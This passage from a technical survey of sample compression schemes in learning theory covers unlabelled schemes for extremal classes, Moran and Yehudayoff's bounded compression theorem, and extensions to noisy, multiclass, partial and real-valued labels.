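Moran and Warmuth give an example with four lines that cut across an ellipse. The lines are the points of the domain, and each region inside the ellipse is a concept, which labels a line 1 or 0 according to the side on which the region lies. A pair of lines is shattered exactly when the lines cross inside the ellipse. Three of the six pairs cross there, so there are eight shattered sets: the empty set, the four single lines and these three pairs. The lines also cut the ellipse into eight regions, so the class is extremal because it has as many concepts as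 shattered sets. It is not maximum, because it would need to shatter all six pairs.

Their scheme has size at most d for every extremal class. The compressor looks for a set D of sample points that can be relabelled in every possible way, with the other sample labels fixed, so that the sample still matches some concept in the class. It enlarges D until no other point can be added, then keeps D with its original labels. The class shatters D, so D has at most d points. The reconstructor finds a labelling of the points outside D that is compatible with every labelling of D, and adds the retained labels.

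There may be several such labellings of the whole domain, but they all agree on the sample. The labellings of the other sample points that are compatible with every labelling of D form an extremal class, and in an extremal class one can get from any concept to any other by changing one label at a time without leaving the class. If this class contained any labelling besides the sample's own, the first step away from the sample's labelling would change the label of a single point, and that point could have been added to D. The rebuilt rule is always a concept in the original class, so the scheme is proper.

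### Summaries without labels

Some schemes don't need the labels of the retained points. The scheme for intersection-closed classes keeps only positive examples, so their labels don't need to be stored. Floyd and Warmuth asked whether every class has an unlabelled scheme of size d. For a maximum class, such a scheme must match each subset of at most d points with a different labelling, because on any finite set of points the class produces exactly as many labellings as there are such subsets. In the class of sets of at most d points, each concept can correspond to the set of its positive points.

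For other maximum classes, the hard part is finding a matching between concepts and subsets that also works on every smaller sample. A matching works if any two concepts differ somewhere on the union of their two subsets. For each sample, exactly one concept then fits the sample and has its subset within it, and the compressor sends that subset.

Kuzmin and Warmuth published a construction of such matchings in 2007, and Rubinstein and Rubinstein published another in 2012. In *Unlabeled Sample Compression Schemes and Corner Peelings for Ample and Maximum Classes*, Chalopin, Chepoi and colleagues (2019) showed that both relied on a false step. Their counterexample is a maximum class of VC dimension 3 that has no corner, which is a concept whose removal leaves an extremal class. The 2012 construction removes corners one at a time, so it cannot start on this class. They also found a correct construction,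 so unlabelled schemes of size d exist for all maximum classes. They left the question open for extremal classes.

*2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) shows that every class of VC dimension 1 has an unlabelled scheme of size 1. But Pálvölgyi and Tardos proved that a class of VC dimension 2, consisting of ten concepts on a circle of five points, has no unlabelled scheme of size 2.

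Any three of the five points have seven of the eight possible labellings. The missing labelling is all 0s if the three points are neighbours and all 1s otherwise. Three points have exactly seven subsets with at most two members. If a scheme of size 2 existed, the rule for each of these subsets would have to give the three points a different one of the seven allowed labellings.

For any three neighbouring points that include i, the rule for the single point i cannot label the other two both 0. If the sample consists of those two points, both labelled 0, its summary is a subset of them, and the resulting rule must label i with a 1 because the class does not allow three 0s. The rule for i has to differ from this rule on the three points, but it would match if it also labelled the other two 0. In the same way, for three points that include i and are not all neighbours, the rule for i cannot label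 the other two both 1.

These restrictions determine every label in the rule for i except the label of i itself. If the rule gave one neighbour of i a 0, the next point beyond that neighbour and the neighbour on the other side would both have to be 1. This is not allowed, because those two points and i are not three neighbouring points. Both neighbours of i are therefore 1, so the two far points are 0.

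At least three of the five points must get the same label from their own rules. If that label is 1, two of the three are neighbours, and their rules agree on both points and on the point opposite them. If it is 0, two of the three are not neighbours, and their rules agree on both points and on the point between them. Either way, two different subsets of three points give the same labelling, which is impossible.

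This class still has an unlabelled scheme of size 3, one more than its VC dimension, which sends all the positive points. Deleting one suitable concept makes size 2 possible. Combining two copies of the class gives VC dimension 4 and an unlabelled scheme of size at most 5, so the excess does not double. Pálvölgyi and Tardos conjecture that for many copies the size per copy stays above 2, but they could not prove it. Their example rules out the "exactly d" form only for unlabelled schemes. It does not affect labelled schemes or unlabelled schemes of size O(d).

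### Balls in sparse graphs

Some recent work aims for near-linear bounds on particular classes. In *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs*, Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues (2026) study graphs in which each concept is a ball, the set of all vertices within some number of steps of a centre. They get a proper scheme of size O(t log t) for graphs of treewidth at most t, where treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Moran and Yehudayoff's general method gives O(t² log t) here, and the rule it produces need not be a ball. For every t, some graph of treewidth t has balls of VC dimension at least t, so by the d/5 bound the scheme size must grow at least linearly in t.

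The same O(t log t) bound holds for cliquewidth, a related measure that can stay small even in dense graphs. If a graph has a set of t vertices that together touch every edge, a scheme of size t + 4 is enough. In planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, balls of radius at most r have a proper scheme of size O(r log r), however large the graph is.

### Embedding a class in a larger one

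A compression scheme for a class also works for every class inside it. Floyd and Warmuth had a scheme for maximum classes, so their work suggested proving the conjecture by showing that every class of VC dimension d lies inside a maximum class of dimension O(d). After Moran and Warmuth found a scheme for extremal classes, placing each class inside an extremal class of dimension O(d) would also suffice.

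The plan works for some families. *Unlabelled Sample Compression Schemes for Intersection-Closed Classes and Extremal Classes* (2022) shows that every intersection-closed class lies in an extremal class of dimension at most 11d, although the direct scheme for these classes is smaller, with at most d examples. For classes in general, *Bounding Embeddings of VC Classes into Maximum Classes* (Rubinstein, Rubinstein and Bartlett, 2014) proves that a maximum class of dimension d + D is enough, where D is the number of concepts by which the class falls short of the Sauer–Shelah–Perles limit. This helps only when D is small. The circle class falls short by six, which gives dimension 8, but the class of all labellings of its five points has dimension only 5. The paper also presents classes for which the dimension must at least double, though doubling would still have been compatible with O(d).

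Chase and colleagues showed that some classes of VC dimension d fit only inside extremal classes whose VC dimension is exponential in d. Their proof uses the dual VC dimension, in which points and concepts swap roles. A set of concepts is dually shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some point is labeled 1 by every concept in one group and 0 by every concept in the other. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest such set. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1 for a class of VC dimension d, but they proved that it is at most 2k + 1 for an extremal class of VC dimension k.

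The proof is topological. It treats each concept as a corner of a cube with one dimension per point of the domain, and fills in every smaller cube whose corners all belong to the class. For an extremal class, this gives a k-dimensional shape without holes. Suppose r concepts are dually shattered, and consider a simplex with r corners, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron. Because the shape has no holes, there is a continuous map from the simplex's surface into it that sends the r corners to the r concepts. If two faces of the simplex share no corner, some point of the domain separates their concepts, so the faces' images do not meet. A relative of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem shows that no such map exists if r is greater than 2k + 1.

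To see how this affects the plan, suppose we have 2^(d+1) − 1 concepts and create one point for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s. These points dually shatter the whole set of concepts, so its dual dimension is 2^(d+1) − 1. Its VC dimension is only d, because shattering d + 1 points would take 2^(d+1) concepts. Any class that contains these concepts has at least the same dual dimension. If that class is extremal and has VC dimension k, then 2k + 1 is at least 2^(d+1) − 1, so k is at least 2^d − 1. With d = 10, an extremal class containing these 2,047 concepts has VC dimension at least 1,023.

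The embedding plan therefore cannot prove the conjecture, since at best it would give schemes of exponential size. This is not evidence against the conjecture. The class just described is hard to embed because its dual dimension is large, but it has fewer than 2^(d+1) concepts, so the majority-vote scheme for finite classes compresses it to d examples.

Even an exponential embedding may not always exist. Chase and colleagues leave open whether every class of VC dimension d is contained in an extremal class whose dimension is bounded by a function of d. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff had already shown that no such bound exists for the maximum classes that come from arrangements of hyperplanes, because classes of VC dimension 2 can require arrangements of arbitrarily high dimension.

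## 2015: Moran and Yehudayoff prove that every VC class can be compressed

At the start of 2015, the size of every known compression scheme for arbitrary classes still grew with something besides the VC dimension d, either the size of the class C or the sample size m. The majority-vote learner keeps up to log₂|C| examples, and boosting keeps O(d log m). Livni and Simon had found a bound independent of the sample size in 2013, but Chernikov notes that it assumes certain other classes built from C also have finite VC dimension. In *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) replaced log|C| with log log|C|. Their scheme keeps k = O(d · 2^d · log log|C|) examples and O(k log k) additional bits.

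The scheme shrinks the class step by step. Two points of the domain are close if at most a fraction ε of the concepts label them differently. We choose representatives so that no two are close to each other but every other point is close to one of them. A packing lemma by David Haussler limits the number of representatives to (4e²/ε)^d*, where d* is the dual VC dimension.

The compressor then compares each sample point with its representative. If some concept fits the sample but labels a sample point x differently from x's representative, the compressor keeps x, and both sides continue with only the concepts that separate the two points in this way, which make up at most a fraction ε of the class. If no such concept exists, each sample point is interchangeable with its representative. Both sides then continue with the labellings of the representatives alone, and the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma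 limits how many of those there are. The side information records which case occurred at each step.

With the best choice of ε, each step reduces log|C| by at least a fixed fraction, which is 1/25 when d = 1. Once the class is small enough, the majority-vote scheme takes over. For d = 1 and 2^1000 concepts, this comes to at most 174 examples instead of 1,000, and for 2^1,000,000 concepts it comes to 343 instead of a million. (Classes with d = 1 have schemes of size 1, so these numbers only illustrate the rate.)

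The bound still doesn't limit the size of the compressed sample for an infinite class such as half-planes. The reconstructor has to work with the class on the whole domain because it isn't given all m sample points, so it can't restrict the class to the finitely many labellings of those points.

### The theorem

Later in 2015, Moran and Yehudayoff removed the dependence on |C| with a different, shorter proof. They showed that every class of VC dimension d has a sample compression scheme of size 2^O(d), regardless of the size of the sample, domain or class. This answered the question at the end of Littlestone and Warmuth's 1986 manuscript. For binary labels, a class is learnable exactly when it has a compression scheme of bounded size.

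The exponential bound follows from a more precise one. A class with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* has a scheme of size O(k log k), where k = O(d · d*). The scheme keeps at most k examples, and the rest of its size is side information.

### A vote among imperfect rules

A PAC learner can use a few well-chosen examples to produce a rule that is right on most of the sample. Naslund (2017), in *Compression and VC-Dimension*, explains that storing those examples isn't enough because the rule may still get some sample points wrong. If all m sample points have equal weight, a rule without mistakes has error below 1/m. Guaranteeing that accuracy takes on the order of dm examples in the worst case, which is no compression. Moran and Yehudayoff instead store several rough rules and take a majority vote.

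For example, suppose the domain has 400 points in four groups of 100, called W, X, Y and Z. The class has four concepts, each of which labels one group 0 and the other three groups 1. Two points in the same group always get the same label, and two points in different groups never both get 0, so the VC dimension is 1. The sample consists of the 300 points in W, X and Y, all labelled 1, so the target must be the concept that labels the points in Z 0.

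Suppose the learner looks at one example and returns a concept that fits it. The table shows which concept the learner returns for each kind of example in the sample.

| Example given to the learner | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a point of W, labelled 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a point of X, labelled 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a point of Y, labelled 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *majority vote of the three rules* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
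| *target concept* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule gets 100 of the 300 sample points wrong, so no single stored example is enough. But the three rules make their mistakes on different points, so two of the three are right at every point, and a majority vote recovers all 300 labels from three stored examples. A better learner would have returned the target immediately, but the proof can only use what the definition of PAC learning guarantees.

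The vote labels every point 1, which no concept in the class does, and it is wrong on all of Z. A compression scheme may output such a rule because the rule only has to be right on the sample. Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme is not proper in general, since its output can fall outside the class. In 2026, Chernikov constructed a proper scheme, also of size 2^O(d).

### Finding a mixture that is right at every point

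The proof has to show that suitable rules exist for any class and any sample. It starts with a proper learner, one that always returns a concept from C. The learner needs s = O(d) examples to reach an error of at most 1/3. By the formula of Blumer and colleagues from the first section, 127d examples are enough.

PAC learning works for every distribution, including any weighting of the sample points alone. Suppose that s random examples from such a distribution give, with positive probability, a concept with error at most 1/3. Then for every weighting of the sample, some s of its examples lead the learner to a concept that is right on at least 2/3 of the weight. In the example with four groups, s is 1. The lightest of W, X and Y carries at most 1/3 of the weight, and one of the three rules is wrong only there.

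So far the rule depends on the weighting. John von Neumann's minimax theorem provides a single mixture of rules that works at every point. The theorem applies to a game in which one player picks a sample point and the other picks a concept that the learner can produce from s sample points. The second player wins if the concept labels the point correctly. Both players may choose at random. By the theorem, it makes no difference in a finite game like this which player has to announce their probabilities first.

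We just saw that whatever weighting of the points the first player announces, the second has a reply that wins with probability at least 2/3. By the theorem, the second player can do as well by announcing a probability distribution over concepts first. At *every* sample point, a concept drawn from this distribution is therefore right with probability at least 2/3. In the example, the distribution gives each of the three rules probability 1/3.

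A weighted vote under this distribution already gets every sample label right. But the distribution may involve a huge number of concepts, each with its own s examples, which could be too many for the compressor to send.

### From a mixture to a short list

The obvious way to shorten the list is to draw T concepts at random from the distribution and give each one vote. At any one sample point, we expect at least 2/3 of the votes to be right. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that no more than half of them are right is at most e^(−T/18). Across all m sample points, the probability that the vote fails at one or more is therefore at most m · e^(−T/18). This bound is below 1 when T exceeds 18 ln m, so some list of T concepts has a correct majority at every sample point.

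This takes 125 concepts for a sample of a thousand and 249 for a sample of a million. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young use the same argument for games in general. They show that a player whose opponent has c possible moves can come within ε of the best result by mixing evenly over slightly more than ln(c)/(2ε²) moves. With s examples for each concept, the compressor would keep O(d log m) examples, the same as with boosting.

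The logarithm comes from the union bound, which counts each of the m sample points as a separate way to fail, though many of these are the same. Any five thresholds cut the line into at most six pieces, and all points in a piece get the same five votes. If the vote is right at one point, it is right at every point in that piece with the same correct label. So even with a million sample points, only a few need to be checked for a given list of thresholds.

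The dual VC dimension d* of any class is its VC dimension with the roles of points and concepts swapped, so that each point labels the concepts. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, the points can label N concepts in at most (N + 1)^d* ways, however many points there are.

We repeat the two-sample argument from the first section with concepts in place of points, comparing the list of T concepts with a second, imaginary list of T concepts. The sample points produce at most (2T + 1)^d* different patterns of labels on the 2T concepts. For each pattern, the chance that the lists differ greatly falls exponentially in T, while the number of patterns grows only like a power of T. So for some T that depends only on d*, a suitable list exists.

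The version of this result that Moran and Yehudayoff use gives a list of O(d*/ε²) concepts. At every point, the share of the list that votes for each label is within ε of that label's probability under the original distribution. They take ε = 1/8, so at least 2/3 − 1/8 = 13/24 of the concepts on the list are right at each sample point, and the majority vote is right on the whole sample. Since ε is fixed, the list has length O(d*), which does not depend on m.

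This step relies on the learner being proper. Its rules all belong to C, so the dual dimension of C limits the patterns of labels that points can produce across them. A learner that returns rules from outside C could produce a much richer set of rules. Moran and Yehudayoff give an example where the class contains only the concept that labels everything 0, and the domain has n ordinary points and 3 log₂ n extra ones. The learner takes three examples. If all three are ordinary, it returns a rule that labels every ordinary point 0 and labels the extra points with a binary encoding of the three points it received.

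This is a valid learner at error 1/3 and confidence 2/3. If the extra points have total probability at most 1/3, its error is also at most 1/3. If their total probability is higher, the chance that all three examples are ordinary is below (2/3)³ = 8/27, which is less than 1/3. But the learner's rules shatter all the extra points. With n = 1,024 there are 30 extra points, so the rules have VC dimension at least 30, although the class has only one concept to learn. The proof works with a learner that is not proper only if the learner's rules have low VC dimension.

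### What the compressor sends

For each concept on the list, the compressor keeps the s examples from which the learner produced it. In total it keeps at most k = sT examples, which is O(d · d*). The reconstructor also needs to match examples to concepts, because the learner would return something else if given all the examples at once. The side information therefore lists the s retained examples for each of the T concepts. Each of the k entries is one of at most k examples, so there are at most k^k possible lists, and k log₂ k bits are enough.

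The reconstructor splits the retained examples into their groups and runs the same learner on each group. This recovers exactly the concepts on the list, and the reconstructor labels each point by their majority vote. Only the compressor uses the weights, the game and the original distribution.

When the dual dimension d* is small, the scheme is reasonably small too. For half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin in r-dimensional space, points and concepts are both vectors, and the label depends only on whether their inner product is positive. Swapping their roles changes nothing, so d and d* are both at most r, and the scheme has size O(r² log r). The SVM keeps fewer examples, a number linear in r, but it relies on geometry that the general scheme doesn't need.

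For a class with a large dual dimension, the compressor may keep an enormous number of examples. If d = 10, d* = 2,047 (the largest possible value), and the hidden constant in the list's length is 1, the list has 64 × 2,047 = 131,008 concepts. With 1,269 examples for each concept, the compressor keeps up to 166 million examples, along with about 27 bits for each example. The simpler union bound gives a shorter list for any real dataset. For a billion examples, that list has 374 concepts, and the compressor keeps about 475,000 examples. The union bound gives a longer list only when the sample has more than 10^3160 examples. The theorem is important because it gives a fixed limit for samples of every size, but it isn't a practical way to shrink a dataset.

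### Where the exponential comes from

The size of the scheme is exponential in d only because d* can be. Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is always less than 2^(d+1). Naslund shows the argument with a small matrix for d = 2. Suppose that eight concepts were dually shattered, so that for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some point labels them in that way. Number the concepts from 0 to 7 and write the numbers in binary:

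000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111.

One assignment of 0s and 1s gives each concept its first digit, another gives the second digit, and another gives the third. There is a point for each of these assignments, and on the three points together the eight concepts produce all eight labellings. The class then shatters three points, which contradicts d = 2. In general, 2^(d+1) dually shattered concepts would lead to d + 1 shattered points, so d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10, this bound is 2,047.

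The previous section described a class that reaches this upper bound. Chase and colleagues note that d* can also be as small as log₂ d, rounded down. For example, the class of all labellings of 1,024 points has d = 1,024 and d* = 10. For classes of this kind, the scheme keeps only O(d log d) examples. For extremal classes, whose d* is at most 2d + 1, k is quadratic in d.

The class that reaches the ceiling compresses to d examples, but Moran and Yehudayoff's bound for it is exponential in d. The gap arises because their method has to find a short list of voters whose majority vote is correct at every point.

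### What the theorem left open

Moran and Yehudayoff left open whether a scheme of size O(d) always exists. The best lower bounds were linear in d and their upper bound was exponential, so even a polynomial bound remained unproven. The scheme also gives only a loose bound on how much data a learner needs. Cai and colleagues point out that an optimal learner needs on the order of d/ε examples at constant confidence, whereas the bound implied by a scheme of exponential size is exponential in d.

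Their proof also has a consequence for two-player games given by a table of 0s and 1s, in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry decides who wins. Suppose the rows, as labellings of the columns, have VC dimension d, and the columns, as labellings of the rows, have VC dimension d*. Then the row player can come within ε of the equilibrium result by choosing uniformly at random from a suitable set of O(d*/ε²) rows, and the column player can do the same with O(d/ε²) columns. These numbers don't depend on the size of the table, unlike those of Lipton and Young, which grow with its logarithm.

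To improve on the exponential bound in general, a proof had to avoid a dependence on d*. Cai and colleagues did this in 2026 by keeping the vote but describing the voters more compactly than by listing separate examples for each, which gave a near-quadratic bound. Moran and colleagues had suggested that their own recursive method, though weaker, might also help to reduce the exponential dependence to a linear one.

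## 2016 to 2026: compression with noise, many labels and real values

Moran and Yehudayoff's theorem shows that learnability and bounded compression are equivalent for classes with two labels, provided some concept in the class fits the sample perfectly. In 2016 David and colleagues asked how much of this equivalence holds when some labels are wrong, when there are more than two labels, or when the labels are real numbers.

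### Noisy labels

An agnostic learner must work even when no concept in the class fits the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule whose true error is within ε of the lowest true error of any concept in the class. An agnostic compression scheme must produce, for every sample, a rule that makes no more mistakes on that sample than the best concept in the class does.

We can turn any ordinary scheme into an agnostic one. Suppose we have 1,000 men labelled for medium build, and the best rectangle gets 970 of the labels right. The compressor finds this rectangle, sets aside the 30 examples it gets wrong, and runs the ordinary rectangle scheme on the other 970. The scheme keeps at most four examples, and because a rectangle fits all 970, the rebuilt rule labels them all correctly. Even if that rule gets the other 30 wrong, it makes no more mistakes than the best rectangle.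 The agnostic scheme has the same reconstructor and the same size as the ordinary one.

This works for any number of labels, but only if every mistake has the same loss. David and colleagues give an example in which the labels are sets of numbers. The loss is 0 if the guess equals the true set, 1/2 if the two sets only overlap, and 1 if they have nothing in common. Each concept gives every point the same set of at most K numbers, so one example is enough to compress a sample that some concept fits. If the K labels in a sample are different one-number sets, the best concept predicts the set of all K numbers and has a loss of 1/2 on each example. It never matches a label exactly, so the compressor has no correctly labelled examples to use. If the numbers come from a large enough range, any scheme of size below K/2 has an average loss of at least 3/4 on some sample of this kind. Combining such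 classes for larger and larger K gives a class that is learnable from clean data but not from noisy data.

### Many labels

A learnable class with many labels always has a summary that grows slowly with the sample. The previous section showed that a majority vote of about 18 ln m rules can correctly label all m examples, and that argument doesn't depend on the number of labels. If a learner needs d₀ examples to reach error 1/3 with probability 2/3, the class has a scheme of size O(d₀ log m · log(d₀ log m)).

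Conversely, suppose a class has a scheme of size m/500 for some large m. Littlestone and Warmuth's bound then limits the error to at most about 1.6% with high probability, so the scheme is a learner, which in turn gives a scheme of size O(log m · log log m). Every class therefore either has a scheme of about logarithmic size or needs one of size proportional to m. The same steps show that a class learnable from clean data is also learnable from noisy data, whatever its set of labels. David and colleagues knew of no proof of this without compression.

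A bounded compression size requires more. The graph dimension d_G is defined by choosing a reference label for each point, then replacing each concept's labels with 1 where they match the reference and 0 where they don't. It is the largest VC dimension that any choice of reference labels can produce. With two labels, it equals the ordinary VC dimension.

To compress, we treat each pair of a point and a possible label as one point of a new binary class. A concept labels the pair (x, y) 1 if it gives x the label y, and 0 otherwise. This class has VC dimension d_G. A sample of photographs labelled "cat", "dog" or "horse" becomes a list of pairs that all have the label 1, and the compressor applies Moran and Yehudayoff's binary scheme to this list. The scheme's rule is a majority vote of concepts. Each concept gives a photograph one label, so at most one label can get more than half of the votes.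 This excludes the rule that labels every pair 1, which would fit the list but give each photograph all three labels. The resulting scheme has size 2^O(d_G), even if there are infinitely many labels.

*Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) generalizes this. If every binary class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size f(d) whose rule is a majority vote of concepts, then every class with many labels and graph dimension d_G has a scheme of size O(f(d_G)). The same bound holds for proper binary schemes, such as Chernikov's. Other binary schemes may have to keep pairs labelled 0, such as "this photograph is not a horse". The compressor must then record the wrong label, here "horse", in the side information, so the size becomes O(f(d_G) log c) for c labels.

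The scheme of Cai and colleagues outputs a weighted majority vote, so the reduction applies to it. The resulting scheme stores O(d_G² log² d_G) examples and O(d_G log² d_G) bits, whereas the previous bound was exponential.

With a finite number c of labels, every learnable class has a finite graph dimension d_G, so learnability and bounded compression remain equivalent. The proof uses the Natarajan dimension d_N, which is the size of the largest set of points for which we can pick two different labels per point such that the class produces every combination of these choices. Learnability requires d_N to be finite, and d_G is at most O(d_N log c). Pabbaraju (2023), in *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression*, derived a compression size of c^O(d_N) from this and asked whether, for fixed d_N, the size must grow like some power of c. The bound of November 2026 shows that it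 need not, since it reduces the size to (d_N log c)², up to smaller logarithmic factors. It remains unclear whether the size has to grow with c at all.

### Partial concepts

A partial concept labels some points 0 or 1 and leaves the others undefined. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) uses such concepts to express assumptions about data. For example, a hyperplane with margin γ labels only the points at distance at least γ from it. A sample is realizable if some partial concept in the class is defined on all its points and labels them correctly. The VC dimension counts only labellings by 0 and 1, and a partial class is still learnable exactly when this dimension is finite.

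With partial concepts, a learner may no longer be able to use concepts from the class. Suppose that each concept labels half of n points 0 and leaves the other half undefined. The VC dimension is 0, and a learner that always answers 0 is never wrong. But a learner that must return one of the partial concepts has to learn which half is defined, which takes a number of examples proportional to n. Moran and Yehudayoff's proof starts from a learner that returns concepts from the class, so it doesn't work for partial concepts.

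Filling in the undefined labels doesn't solve the problem either. Alon and colleagues found a partial class of VC dimension 1 whose VC dimension becomes infinite however the labels are filled in. *Ramsey Obstructions to Disambiguation* (2026) proves that for half-spaces with a large margin, no way of filling them in keeps the VC dimension bounded independently of the space's dimension. The perceptron still gives these half-spaces a compression scheme of bounded size, but some other partial classes have no such scheme.

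The proof uses graph colouring. A biclique is a graph whose vertices form two sides, with an edge from every vertex on the left to every vertex on the right. Suppose the edges of a graph can be divided into n bicliques, with each edge in exactly one. The bicliques are the points of the domain, and each vertex of the graph is a partial concept. The concept's value at a biclique is 0 if the vertex is on the left side, 1 if the vertex is on the right side, and undefined if the vertex is on neither.

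A triangle with corners a, b and c divides into two bicliques. The first has a on the left and b and c on the right, and the second has b on the left and c on the right. Concept a labels the first biclique 0 and leaves the second undefined. Concept b labels the first 1 and the second 0, and concept c labels both 1.

The VC dimension of such a class is 1. If the class shattered two bicliques, some vertex u would be on the left in both and some vertex v on the right in both. The edge between u and v would then belong to both bicliques, but no edge belongs to more than one biclique in the division.

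Suppose the class has a scheme of size k. There are at most n^O(k) possible summaries, so the reconstructor can produce at most that many rules. For each vertex, we compress all the bicliques on which its concept is defined and use the resulting rule as the vertex's colour. Two vertices joined by an edge have opposite labels on the biclique that contains the edge, so their rules differ and they get different colours. The scheme therefore gives a proper colouring of the graph with n^O(k) colours.

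Balodis and colleagues showed in 2021 that some graphs that divide into n bicliques need at least n^((log n)^(1 − o(1))) colours, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. So k must be at least about (log n)^(1 − o(1)), which is only slightly less than log n. Giving each of these graphs a separate domain and combining the classes produces one learnable partial class that has no compression scheme of bounded size.

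A bounded size is possible again if the rule is allowed to get a fraction ε of the sample wrong. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) gives such a scheme for partial classes of finite VC dimension.

### Infinitely many labels

A class with infinite graph dimension can still have a sample compression scheme. Suppose that each finite set A of points defines a concept that gives the points in A a nonzero label unique to A and labels all other points 0. The graph dimension is infinite because, for any finite set of points and any subset of it, some concept labels the points in the subset 0 and the rest of the set nonzero. If a sample contains a nonzero label, one example with that label identifies the concept. Otherwise, the reconstructor can label every point 0.

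Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a class with infinitely many possible labels is learnable exactly when its Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension is finite. The DS dimension is the size of the largest set of points with the following property. The class contains a finite collection of concepts in which, for each concept and each point, another concept in the collection gives that point a different label and the rest of the set the same labels. Their learner is a compression scheme whose size grows like a power of log m.

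Pabbaraju showed that some growth is unavoidable, by turning the partial class above into one without undefined labels. All of a concept's undefined values become a new label that no other concept uses. In the triangle, concept a now gives one biclique the label 0 and the other the label 2. Every sample from the partial class is also a sample from the new one, so the new class is at least as hard to compress.

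The DS dimension remains 1. Suppose two points gave a dimension of 2, and one of their labellings used a concept's private label at one point. Another concept would need to have the same private label there and a different label at the other point, but no other concept uses that private label. All the labellings would therefore use only 0s and 1s, which the VC dimension of the partial class rules out. So the new class is learnable, but every compression scheme for it needs size at least about (log m)^(1 − o(1)). The scheme of David and colleagues nearly matches this bound, with size O(log m · log log m).

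### Several guesses and altered inputs

A list learner may return several labels for each point and is right if the true label is among them. Hanneke, Moran and Waknine (2024), in *List Sample Compression and Uniform Convergence*, show that bounded compression can fail for list learning even with only three labels. They take the partial class from the graph construction and replace every undefined value with the label 2. The resulting class can be learned with two guesses, because a learner can ignore the examples labelled 2, learn from the others whether to guess 0 or 1, and always guess 2 as well. But no compression scheme of bounded size produces correct lists of two labels for this class.

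For any k, Hanneke and colleagues construct a class with finitely many labels that is learnable with lists of two labels but has no compression scheme of bounded size, even with lists of k labels. They combine several copies of the partial class, so that a concept has to label a point in each copy at once. List-learnable classes do always have schemes of size O(log m).

The same partial class provides a counterexample when an adversary can alter inputs after training. Attias and colleagues give each point a twin that the adversary may substitute for it. Each concept in the new class gives a point and its twin the same label where the partial concept is defined and different labels where it isn't, so it can resist the adversary only on defined points. The new class is learnable under this attack but has no compression scheme of bounded size. However, if a class has finite VC dimension d and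 each input has at most M possible versions, a binary scheme of size f(d) gives a robust scheme of size O(f(d) log M). The extra bits identify which altered version of an example the compressor needs.

### Real-valued predictions

When labels are real numbers, exact compression of noisy data can fail even for the simplest task. Suppose the learner has to predict m numbers between 0 and 1 with a single number, and its loss is the average squared error. The mean of the m numbers minimizes this loss, so an exact agnostic scheme would have to recover the mean from a few of them.

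David and colleagues show by counting that this is impossible. Take 1,000 numbers such that no two sets of ten have the same average. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten, but only about 2.7 × 10^14 summaries of at most five of the numbers and five bits, so some sets with different averages must share a summary. In general, no scheme of size m/2 or less works.

Allowing a small extra error ε removes the problem. If we draw 1/ε numbers from the sample at random, with repetition, the expected squared error of their average is at most ε above the minimum, so at least one such draw has an error within ε of the minimum. For ε = 0.01, 100 numbers are enough for a sample of any size.

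For any bounded loss, a class is learnable exactly when it has an approximate scheme for every ε. The proof that a learnable class has such schemes is short. If the sample is treated as the whole distribution, the learner can reach error ε from enough random draws. Some set of draws must therefore succeed, and the compressor keeps that set.

To get smaller schemes, Attias and colleagues again reduce the problem to binary labels. Each function f in the original class becomes a binary function that takes a pair (x, y) and outputs whether f(x) is at most y. The VC dimension of this binary class equals the pseudo-dimension d_P of the original class. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of points that can each be given a threshold so that functions in the class fall above and below the thresholds in every combination.

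With ε = 0.1, an example with value 0.37 becomes two binary examples, "at most 0.3" labeled no and "at most 0.4" labeled yes. The compressor applies a binary scheme to all such examples. If the scheme takes a majority vote, the vote changes from no to yes only once as y rises from 0 to 1, because each voter does. The reconstructor returns the first grid value with a yes, here 0.4. Each retained example needs at most two extra bits to identify which of its binary examples to use, so the size is O(f(d_P)), independent of ε. With the scheme of Cai and colleagues, this is about d_P², up to logarithmic factors.

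When some function fits the data exactly, an exact scheme is also possible. Attias and colleagues prove that d_G is at most 4d_P if we treat every real number as a separate label. The size of their exact scheme was exponential in d_P, but the newer bound reduces it to about d_P² here too, up to logarithmic factors.

The pseudo-dimension can be infinite for a learnable class. Nondecreasing functions from the line to [0, 1] are an example, because if the thresholds increase from point to point, these functions can realize every pattern of values above and below them, however many points there are. The fat-shattering dimension avoids this by requiring the functions to clear each threshold by a margin γ. For these functions with γ = 0.1, it is 5. Earlier approximate schemes had size exponential in this dimension. *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (2026)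 gives an approximate scheme for noisy data, with size close to linear in the dimension.

### Gaussian mixtures and concepts with several inputs

Compression can also help estimate a distribution from unlabelled draws. For example, two draws can encode a Gaussian on the line with unknown mean and standard deviation if one lies near the point one standard deviation above the mean and the other near the point one standard deviation below. Their midpoint is close to the mean, and half the distance between them is close to the standard deviation. Among 1,000 draws, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one lies within 0.01 standard deviations of the upper point, and the same chance for the lower point.

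A compressor with access to the distribution could pick these two draws. The learner doesn't have that access, so it tries all 499,500 pairs and uses further draws to choose among the resulting Gaussians. For a mixture of three Gaussians, the compressor could pick six draws and add some bits to encode the mixing weights. The learner doesn't need information about which Gaussian produced which draw, because it tries every assignment.

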